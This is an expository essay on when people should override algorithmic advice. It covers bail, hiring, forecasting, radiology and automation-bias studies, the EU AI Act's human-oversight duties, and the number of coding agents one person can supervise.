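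The last step separates a judge's skill from her strictness. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the software does but releases fewer of them will override it often, yet she will match its misconduct rate once the release rates are equal. The method assumes that the line continues beyond the data. It doesn't have to continue far, because at most cut-offs many judges release nearly everyone. Other ways of extending the line gave similar results.

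### Bail judges against the algorithm

The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The software recommended detention in about 16 per cent of cases. Judges overrode 18 per cent of all recommendations, including 54 per cent of those to detain and 12 per cent of those to release.

On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. The table lists this estimate with the other main figures, all calculated at the judges' actual release rate of 83 per cent.

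| Who picks the people to release | Misconduct among those released | Misconduct per 100 defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 15.9% | 13.2 |
| Chance | 14.7% | 12.2 |
| Software | 13.5% | 11.2 |

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the software and that 69 per cent did worse than chance. The second figure is uncertain, with a 95 per cent margin of error from about 41 to 97 per cent. They also point out that releasing everybody would have produced a lower misconduct rate among those released than the judges' choices did. However, total misconduct would have risen from about 13 to 15 cases per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free.

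The results were similar when the researchers allowed for other aims the judges might have had, such as preventing violent crime. They tried counting only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violence, and they also tried weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the software. Judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for sampling error, so luck does not fully explain the differences between judges.

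The researchers compared judges who very probably did worse than the software with all the other judges, to find out what set the better ones apart. They called the second group "high-skill", but it included anyone whose estimated probability of doing worse was below 90 per cent, so some of its members may not have beaten the software. The two groups overrode the software about equally often and for similar defendants. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict which group a judge belonged to, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

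The groups did differ in how they used facts that the software lacked. For each group, the researchers trained a new algorithm to predict the judges' decisions from the data available to the original software. The new algorithm copied how the judges usually weighed those data and left out everything else that influenced them. High-skill judges did better than the algorithm trained on their decisions, so the other influences were useful on balance. Low-skill judges did worse than the algorithm trained on theirs, so for them the other influences were mostly noise.

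Some of the noise had identifiable sources. Low-skill judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to warnings in the file, such as a threat to a witness. After a different defendant was arrested for serious violence while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. In a survey, they attached more importance than high-skill judges did to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

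These judges had little chance to collect private information in person. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. A judge who questions defendants at length might learn more, or might form more irrelevant impressions.

Other research also finds errors among judges. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports the economist Ashesh Rambachan's estimate that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This estimate isn't directly comparable with the previous findings because it doesn't come from comparing each judge with a particular program at the same release rate.

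Pressuring judges to follow the software's recommendations may not help much. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow its detention recommendations just before the vote. Misconduct rates hardly changed, and the judges went back to their usual practice afterwards.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

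In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. According to the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, managers learned whether each applicant was in the highest, middle or lowest group. The firms encouraged managers to use the results but left the hiring decision to them.

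The firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, so the researchers could compare hires with and without it. Testing increased the time new workers stayed in the job by about 15 per cent. This shows that the test was informative, but managers could still have improved on it by making exceptions, such as hiring someone from the middle group while a top-group applicant was available.

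The researchers could not observe how long the rejected applicants would have stayed, so they compared managers instead. Managers who make more exceptions should end up with better workers if they rely mainly on private information, and with worse workers if their exceptions mainly reflect bias or poor judgement. Hoffman and colleagues found that, among managers with similar applicants, those who appeared to go against the test more often made worse hires on average.

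The finding concerns managers' overall records, so it doesn't show that any particular exception was a mistake. Length of stay is also an incomplete measure of a good hire, because a manager may knowingly choose a faster worker who is likely to leave sooner.

In the hiring study, managers who overrode recommendations more often had worse results, but in the bail study, how often judges did so was unrelated to their skill. A firm might therefore find its worst decision-makers by looking only at override rates, but a court would learn little about its judges' skill that way.

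### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

The hiring test and the bail software worked as designed, but overrides can also protect against software that malfunctions. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied such a case in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Software gives them a risk score for each report, and for a time a technical fault made some of the scores wrong.

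The researchers compared the scores the workers had seen with corrected ones. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information to judge by, including what the caller had told them.

A fault of this kind makes the override test easier to pass. When a program is right 88 per cent of the time, cases where it is probably wrong are hard to find. If a fault makes it wrong in 60 per cent of some group of cases, even reversing every recommendation in that group would help. The workers' success therefore doesn't contradict the bail results. The comparison shows that workers responded to errors in the scores, but because a corrected score is still only a prediction, it can't establish that the children were better off.

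### Merchants and sales forecasts

Retailers can test overrides more directly than courts can, because they can follow the software in some shops and the person in others. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes such a test at a car parts retailer. The software recommended removing certain products from certain stores, and the retailer's merchants could keep them. For each of 4,397 products, the retailer followed the software in a randomly chosen 15 per cent of the stores and the merchant in the rest.

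The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent overall. They raised it for products in the growth stage, when sales are still building up, but lowered it for mature and declining products. This is probably because the software has little sales history to learn from when a product is new, while the merchant may know which cars are coming in for repair. For an old product, the sales record already contains most of what the merchant knows.

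A later experiment found the opposite result on average. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, studied merchants at a spare-parts chain who could change the demand forecast that the inventory software used in its calculation. Their changes raised profitability by 4.92 per cent compared with full automation. The growth stage can't be the whole explanation here, since only 521 of the 17,476 products studied were in it.

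One possible explanation is that the merchants knew something about demand but were worse than the software at turning it into a stocking decision. Changing the forecast would let them use what they knew without having to make that decision themselves. But the experiments also involved different decisions and products, so comparing them does not test this explanation.

Forecasts provide much larger samples. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues analysed how staff at four supply-chain companies adjusted forecasts produced by software. Small adjustments tended to reduce accuracy and larger ones tended to improve it, as Baek, Fu and colleagues note in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026).

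Suppose a planner adjusts a software forecast every week for 50 weeks. In 45 of those weeks, she has no special knowledge but still moves the forecast by 5 units. In the other 5, she knows that a customer will order an extra 100 units, and she raises the forecast by 80. If the software's forecast is otherwise exact, her small changes add 45 × 5 = 225 units of error, and her large ones remove 5 × 80 = 400. She improves the forecasts overall, but she would improve them more if she left them alone in the ordinary weeks.

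In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Goodwin, De Baets and a co-author later analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward ones usually improved it, especially if they were large. Optimism may be part of the reason, since a sales team has an incentive to believe that a promotion will succeed but seldom lowers a forecast without bad news. The size of an adjustment is therefore not a sufficient guide to whether it will help, because a large increase may come from either optimism or knowledge.

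*Against Your Better Judgment?* draws on a survey of 149 forecasters and four case studies. It concludes that many organisations would be more accurate if they followed basic principles such as limiting manual adjustments to forecasts.

### People, language models and inventory software

The merchants worked with conventional software, while Baek and colleagues added a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, and tested several ways of dividing an inventory task. The task is to decide how much of a product to order in each period. Each sale earns a profit, unsold items cost money to store, and customers who find the shelf empty don't return.

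The conventional software estimates demand from past sales and sets a target stock level. It then orders enough to bring the stock in the shop and on its way up to that target, subject to a cap. The language model also receives the product description and usually the date. It can follow the software's recommendation or override it.

The researchers first ran this arrangement without people on 1,320 test cases. They scored profit as a share of what the shop would earn if it met all demand and never had leftovers.

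| Conditions | Software alone | Language model may override |
|---|---|---|
| Steady demand | 0.802 | 0.771 |
| Rising demand | 0.626 | 0.761 |
| Irregular deliveries, some lost | 0.154 | 0.385 |

The language model's overrides had the same strengths and weaknesses as a person's. The model detected trends and missing deliveries that the software couldn't allow for, but when demand was steady, it sometimes mistook random variation for a real change.

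In the human part of the study, 69 people in a classroom experiment played up to three games based on real sales of H&M clothing. Each game used a different division of work, assigned at random.

| Division of work | Average score |
|---|---|
| Software decides | 0.376 |
| Software recommends, person decides | 0.466 |
| Language model decides after seeing the software's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Language model decides, person gives guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
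| Language model recommends and explains, person decides | 0.534 |

In the best arrangement, the person saw both recommendations and the language model's reasons, then made the final decision on every order. This arrangement scored about 10 per cent higher than the better of two baselines: the language model without a person, and a person with the conventional software but no language model.

Occasional guidance was much less useful. The language model scored slightly lower with it than with no guidance, although the difference is within the margin of error. Baek and colleagues warn that stronger models or a better way of giving guidance could change this ranking.

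Players helped, for example, when a delivery was lost. Suppose the target is 200 units, the shop has 50, and another 100 are listed as on their way but will never arrive. The software counts those 100 and orders 50, while a player who realises they are lost orders 150. The language model sometimes noticed such losses too, but in other cases it followed the software, and players ordered more than the model recommended. In summer, players ordered fewer blazers than the model recommended, and as autumn approached they ordered more than it recommended.

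People working with a machine can have a higher average score than either the machine or the people alone, even if no individual gets a better result than one of the two would have achieved alone. Suppose the machine scores 50, and two players score 40 and 60 without it. If the first player copies the machine and the second ignores it, they score 50 and 60. Their average of 55 is above both the machine's score and the players' solo average, which are each 50, but each player has only matched the higher of their own solo score and the machine's.

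Baek and colleagues couldn't observe the same player in the same game with and without the language model, so they compared groups. For each unassisted player, they took the higher of the player's score and the machine's. If 70 per cent of these scores are 50 or below, but only 30 per cent of assisted players score 50 or below, at least 40 per cent of players must have gained. In general, for any score t,

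share of players who gain ≥ F_a(t) − F_b(t),

where F_a(t) is the share of the better-of-two scores at or below t, and F_b(t) is the share of assisted scores at or below t. The researchers used the value of t with the largest gap, which gave minimum shares of 60, 30 and 36 per cent in the three games.

The two lower figures are weak evidence. With about 20 players in each group, chance alone would typically produce a largest gap of nearly 20 percentage points. The first game was the only one with a clearly positive average gain on this measure. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the arrangement worked across the three games together, but weaker evidence that it works for every product.

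The tests without people may also help explain why the two merchant experiments differed. When deliveries were reliable, the best arrangement was for the language model to estimate demand and the software to calculate the order. This scored 0.709 on artificial demand patterns, compared with 0.689 when the language model could override the software's order. When deliveries could disappear, allowing overrides worked better, scoring 0.385 compared with 0.218. Correcting the inputs works well if the calculation is sound, but somebody has to be able to override the result if the calculation relies on a false assumption.

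### What helpful overrides have in common

Helpful overrides were usually based on a specific fact that the machine lacked or had misread, such as a lost delivery or a defendant's need for treatment. A general feeling that the recommendation was too high or too low was a poorer basis for overriding it. Asking people to name the fact behind an override might therefore help, although none of these studies tested this.

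The evidence for making overrides large and infrequent comes mostly from forecasting, where small, routine changes did the most damage. The hiring results also support overriding infrequently, but the bail results don't, because skilled and unskilled judges overrode the software equally often. The advice about size doesn't apply to bail because the decision is either to release or to detain.

Feedback may explain some of the remaining disagreement. The inventory players learned the demand after every period, even when they had sold out, so they could tell whether their last order was too large or too small. Bail judges never find out what a detained defendant would have done, which may be why years of experience did not make them better at overriding. No study here gave some people feedback and withheld it from others, so this explanation is plausible but not directly tested.

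An organisation can create some of the missing feedback by following the machine's recommendation in a random share of the cases where people want to override it. The car-parts retailer did this in 15 per cent of its stores and learned which products its merchants understood better than the software. A court could not as easily release people at random against a judge's decision, so it has to rely on comparisons between judges.

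## Why people accept wrong advice and reject right advice

A doctor can have good reasons for following a wrong recommendation. To call her choice biased, researchers therefore need a standard for how far the advice should have changed her mind, which probability theory provides.

### Combining advice with one's own evidence

The *odds* of a disease are its probability divided by the probability that it is absent, so a 10 per cent chance means odds of 1/9. Evidence multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio* (LR), which is how often the evidence appears in people with the disease divided by how often it appears in people without it. Two pieces of evidence are independent, in the sense needed here, if one says nothing about the other once we know whether the patient has the disease. In that case their ratios multiply, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

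log odds after advice = log prior odds + log LR(own evidence) + log LR(advice)

Reliable evidence has a ratio far from 1, so it counts for more. A warning that is equally common in sick and healthy people has a ratio of 1, whose logarithm is zero.

Suppose 10 per cent of the patients who come to a doctor with a certain complaint have a blood clot. One of these patients has a swollen calf, which is three times as common in patients with a clot as in those without one. A program that uses only a blood test gives a warning that is six times as common in patients with a clot. The odds of a clot are then 1/9 × 3 × 6 = 2, a probability of 67 per cent. In natural logarithms, the same calculation is a sum, −2.20 + 1.10 + 1.79 = 0.69.

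The doctor alone would have put the chance of a clot at 25 per cent, and the program alone at 40. The combined figure is higher than both because each had evidence of a clot that the other lacked. Averaging the two estimates would have given a figure that was far too low.

Now suppose the doctor typed the swollen calf into the program. The warning still has a ratio of 6, but a factor of 3 comes from the calf and only a factor of 2 from the blood test. She should multiply her own odds by 2, which gives 40 per cent. If she multiplies them by 6, she counts the calf twice and gets 67 per cent.

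Counting shared evidence twice can even raise an estimate that should fall. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a lung condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance at 50 per cent, and a program examining the same image puts it at 25 per cent. Because 25 per cent is higher than the 10 per cent rate among patients, she may take it as further evidence of disease. If the program's reading were independent of hers, it would triple the odds and raise her estimate to 75 per cent.

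But a program looking at the same shadow would usually give a higher figure if the condition were present than if it were absent. Suppose that, among patients she rates at 50 per cent, one in five of those with the condition and two in five of those without it get a figure of about 25 from the program. That figure then halves the odds that a patient has the condition, so she should lower her estimate to 33 per cent.

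### How radiologists used a program's predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) compared this standard with the behaviour of 227 professional radiologists. They read past patients' chest X-rays with no other information, with the patient's clinical history, with predictions from a program called CheXpert, or with both. CheXpert used only the X-ray and gave a probability for each possible condition.

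Most radiologists saw different patients in each condition. Another 33 assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between assessments of the same patient, and 35 assessed 50 patients first without the program and then with it. These repeated assessments let the researchers see how the predictions changed a radiologist's opinion of the same case.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The main results concern two broad categories: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

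The program was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18 per cent closer to its own, but did not make them more accurate on average. The clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 per cent, so they had useful information that the program lacked. An ideal combination of the program's prediction and a radiologist's own reading would have been more accurate than 86 per cent of the radiologists.

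The average combined gains in some cases with losses in others. Radiologists did better with the program when it predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. They also did better with it when they had been unsure themselves, and worse when they had been confident that the condition was absent.

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of the log-odds formula with two weights:

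log odds with advice = b × log LR(advice) + d × log odds without advice

A rational reader would have b = d = 1 and would adjust the likelihood ratio for what she had already seen in the image. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, and the radiologists treated the program's prediction as independent of their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues call the low weight on advice *automation neglect* and the failure to adjust for shared evidence *signal dependence neglect*. The table applies their estimates to the two examples above.

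| | Person alone | Program alone | Correct combination | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence of a clot | 25% | 40% | 67% | 38% |
| The same X-ray | 50% | 25% | 33% | 57% |

The doctor in the first example loses most of the benefit by giving the program too little weight, but she still moves in the right direction. If that were the only error, the predictions could not have made anyone worse off. The harm in the second example comes from ignoring the overlap.

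The same distinction explains why the average effect was close to zero. The researchers sorted the repeated readings by what would happen if a radiologist ignored the overlap but otherwise weighed the prediction correctly. Error is the gap between the radiologist's probability and the panel's answer (1 for yes, 0 for no).

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in average error with the program |
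|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, but not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Moves the right way, but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes add up to about +0.002, so the gains and losses almost cancel out.

Agarwal and colleagues preregistered their main comparison but not this modelling. Individual radiologists varied widely, and about 48 per cent improved with the program. However, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found that people gave the advice too little weight.

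The researchers then worked out who should decide each case. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and varied the assumed cost of a missed diagnosis. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the program should decide nearly every case alone if a miss costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take on up to 51 per cent of cases, mostly without seeing the program's prediction. If radiologists used the prediction rationally, they should see it in every case they take on, but in practice they often did better without it.

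Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the study, argued for a similar separation of roles in an editorial with the physician Eric Topol, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). The routing rules for test questions described earlier hardly improved on the better single source, but they did not count time savings, and part of the gain here comes from saving radiologists' time. The calculation treats the radiologists' errors as fixed, considers one condition at a time and uses a program published in 2019. Better training or a program that reads clinical histories could change how the work should be divided.

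### When the advice is deliberately wrong

A program's mistakes tend to fall on difficult cases, where people also do badly. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) tested 69 physicians and found that they were less accurate on the cases the program got wrong, even when they had not seen its answer. To measure automation bias, researchers therefore plant errors in the advice or compare people's accuracy on the same cases with and without it.

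In the 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists were shown suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The last column below averages the published results for those 40, weighted by the 28 correct and 12 wrong suggestions.

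| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

A reader who copied every suggestion would have scored 70 per cent, and only the most experienced readers did that well. All three groups gave a wrong rating to nearly a fifth of the mammograms where the suggestion was right, so the same people were accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice.

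The experiment had no unaided readings, so it doesn't show how many of the 12 mammograms the readers would have rated correctly on their own. Ten correct suggestions in a row may also have made them trust the system more than they would trust one with a 30 per cent error rate in practice.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of a commercial program's real errors. Ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 cases without the program and again with it six weeks later. Where the program had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without it to 39 per cent with it. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases, 0.44 compared with 0.47, which suggests that the readers searched a little less actively.

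When the program had wrongly marked a healthy breast, the readers correctly cleared 39 per cent of cases with it, up from 21 per cent without it. Automation bias alone would have lowered this figure. The readers may have become less willing to recall patients generally, which would lower detection and raise the number of healthy patients cleared. Because everyone read without the program first, the study cannot fully separate the program's influence from a change between the two rounds.

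Language models give advice as fluent text. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, gave 44 physicians six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the cases.

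Physicians with sound advice scored 84.9 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the groups differed by 14 percentage points on this score and by 18.3 points in how often their leading diagnosis was right. If the flawed advice affected only the three cases that contained errors, the loss on those cases was about twice as large. The groups differed even though only about 70 per cent of the physicians consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

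The trial compared wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so part of the difference reflects help that the group given wrong advice didn't get. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline. It reports that wrong recommendations lowered their accuracy significantly below that baseline, while right ones made a correct decision far more likely.

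### Losing confidence in an algorithm

Other experiments found people too reluctant to use a machine. In the five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants watched an algorithm make forecasts, a person make them, both, or neither, then chose whether the algorithm's or the person's future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the person. People lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human forecaster after the same mistake.

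Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

The findings are compatible because the participants were in different situations. People seem readiest to accept an algorithm's advice when they have not seen it make mistakes, when the alternative is a stranger's opinion, and when they have no expertise of their own. They resist it more after seeing it make mistakes or when it competes with their own judgement. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* also reports a suggestion that people judge algorithms differently when deciding for others than for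 themselves, but leaves the question to future research.

People don't always reject a program's advice after seeing it make mistakes. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced a program that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots it flagged at first, but 12 per cent by the second year. They may have learned that it was usually right or stopped checking so carefully, and the rejection rate alone doesn't show which.

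Dietvorst and colleagues also found a way to reduce aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts, even slightly. Some changes make good forecasts worse, as planners' small routine adjustments tended to do in the supply-chain studies, but a tight limit on the changes keeps the loss of accuracy small.

### What the remedies gain and cost

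Tests of a remedy for automation bias should measure how people respond to right advice as well as wrong advice. Suppose a program is right in 85 of 100 cases, and a new procedure makes people reject an additional 20 per cent of the wrong recommendations and an additional 5 per cent of the right ones. The procedure removes at most 3 errors (0.20 × 15) but adds about 4 (0.05 × 85), so people become less accurate overall.

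A common proposal is that people should form an opinion before they see the machine's. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a workflow in which the radiologist reads the image and records an impression before the program's output appears. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* Those who had to commit to a provisional answer first took no longer to finish the task. They agreed with the program less often when its advice was wrong, but also when it was right.

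Giving an estimate before seeing the program's advice preserves people's own evidence, but it doesn't teach them how to combine that evidence with the program's. In Agarwal and colleagues' repeated readings, some radiologists always gave their own estimate first, and the errors in weighing the advice still appeared in the combined data.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) compared several ways of making people think before accepting advice. Participants had to give their own answer first, wait for the recommendation, or click to request it. Taken together, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than showing the recommendation with an explanation did, but they did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

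A delay is a greater burden when the task is short. A 30-second wait would add less than a fifth to the 2.8 minutes that Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists spent on a patient. It would more than double the median reading time in the British mammography study, which was 25 seconds when the program marked nothing, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

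Explaining a recommendation can make people more likely to accept it, whether it is right or wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people spot bad recommendations, using tasks such as judging the tone of reviews and answering law-school admission questions. People and AI did better together than either did alone, but explanations did not increase the gain.

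In later work with language models, the effect of explanations depended on the reader. In a study reported in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, explanations raised lay people's diagnostic accuracy by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 per cent when it was wrong. If these are percentage points from the same starting level, the AI must be right more than about 62 per cent of the time (21 / (13 + 21)) for explanations to help lay people on balance. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation.

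That finding is more reassuring than the trial in Pakistan, where trained physicians did worse with flawed advice. The results may differ because physicians can check an explanation more easily against an image than against a short written case, but neither study tested this.

Showing a probability with each recommendation can help people decide how far to trust it, but only if they can interpret it. CheXpert showed radiologists a probability for every prediction, and they did worse when it was in the uncertain middle range. They needed to know how to interpret it in light of what they had already seen. Withholding uncertain predictions would avoid this harm, but it would also deprive people who could use them well.

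**Warnings on doubtful cases.** Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried a more direct signal in a successor to the physician trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a traffic light for each case. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families.

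The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best direct evidence that an interface can limit the damage from a language model's mistakes. The trial doesn't show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light caused the improvement, because everyone who got the warnings saw both.

The warnings may also work less well on natural errors. The researchers inserted the errors on purpose, so other models had a good chance of recognising them. Shi and colleagues found that two language models shared more mistakes with each other than either shared with people, and the traffic light will be green if all the models make the same mistake.

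False alarms are another problem. Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and the light turns red for 8 of these and for 18 of the 90 correct ones. The physician then has 26 warnings to investigate, 18 of them about correct recommendations. If she starts to ignore the warnings, she loses their protection, but if she rejects every recommendation with a red light, she also rejects 18 correct ones.

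Developers of mammography programs face a similar choice about how readily the program should mark an area. Taib and colleagues advised them to minimise the cancers the program misses, because readers may dismiss false marks but tend to overlook what is left unmarked. However, the median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

### The legal duty to know about automation bias

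Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, policing and public services, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

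These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act itself lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The National Law Review reported both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green compared 41 such policies with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies may therefore do harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable and by shifting blame from the institutions that adopt the algorithms to the people who operate them.

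The physician trials support part of this argument. Flawed advice lowered physicians' scores even after they had twenty hours of training in the strengths and weaknesses of language models. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped, but being aware of the problem did not prevent the drop in scores.

One reply is that Article 14 requires providers to design systems for effective oversight, not just to make overseers aware of problems. People's ability to catch errors does depend on what they see. The traffic lights raised physicians' scores, and child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, who had other information about each report, were less likely to follow recommendations based on faulty scores. Green's evidence shows that people often fail as overseers under existing arrangements, but not that they must fail under better ones.

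This reply depends on somebody testing the arrangement, and Article 14 does not itself require an experiment showing that overseers catch errors. Under Green's proposal, before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could review both the justification and the evidence. The agency could gather some of that evidence as the physician trials did, by planting known errors among sound recommendations and counting how many of each its staff reject.

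## Supervising several AI agents at once

A programmer can now start several coding agents, each of which writes and runs code for minutes or hours without help. A 3-Hirn coordinator had to attend to every move, but a programmer can start more agents while the others run. *Fan-out* is the number of agents that one person can keep usefully at work. In the early 2000s, researchers who studied robot operators worked out how to calculate it.

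### From neglect time to fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start with a robot that nobody is attending to. A simple robot told to drive in one direction makes progress until it meets a rock, then stops and waits. Its *neglect time* (NT) is how long it can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. The *interaction time* (IT) is how long the person then needs to get it working properly again. Each robot takes up IT minutes of the person's time in every NT + IT minutes, so the number of robots that would fill all of that time is

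fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1.

Suppose a coding agent works unattended for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention. Fan-out is 20/5 + 1 = 5. The programmer deals with the first agent for 5 minutes, then with the other four for 5 minutes each. When she has finished, the first agent has been running for 20 minutes and needs her again.

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) used the same idea to work out how much time a robot leaves its operator for other tasks. Olsen and Goodrich describe an experiment in which people did mental arithmetic while driving a robot. Participants completed many more problems when the controls were more autonomous.

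A longer neglect time doesn't always help. A designer can lengthen it by making the robot slower, or by having it accept instructions so elaborate that writing them takes more time than the robot saves. A robot can also look effective when it isn't, for example by driving quickly towards its target down a dead end. Coding agents have this problem too, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may keep producing code.

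### Waiting and reorientation

The formula assumes that agents need help one at a time and get it at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time an agent spends waiting (WT), either because the operator is busy with another one or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

They count *reorientation*, the time it takes to recall what an agent was doing, as part of IT. Suppose the programmer's 5 minutes didn't include reorientation, which takes her another 2 minutes, and that an agent waits 3 minutes on average.

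| | NT | IT | WT | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 20 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| With reorientation | 20 | 7 | 0 | 3.9 |
| With reorientation and waiting | 20 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

A supervisor with three agents on a 30-minute cycle is busy for 21 minutes, or 70 per cent of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed much worse above that level.

In a test of the idea, 12 people each supervised four simulated military drones. Including the waiting time lowered the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software that helped the operator. Most of the waiting came from operators not noticing a problem, which averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds in queues. Even when the software armed and fired the drones' weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, the predicted fan-out fell by 36 per cent.

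Operators struggled most with software that highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. When they had nothing else to do, they fixated on improving the schedule and missed drones that needed attention. Only three people used each version, so the results are rough. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a newer model and reports that it is more accurate than its predecessors.

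For a coding agent, interaction time usually grows with neglect time, because a longer run leaves more code to read. If a programmer needs 2 minutes to reorient herself, plus a quarter of a minute for each minute the agent has worked, she needs 5 minutes after a 12-minute run and 17 minutes after an hour-long run. Fan-out is 3.4 in the first case and 4.5 in the second. It can't exceed 1/0.25 + 1 = 5, however long the runs become, unless she reads less of what the agents write.

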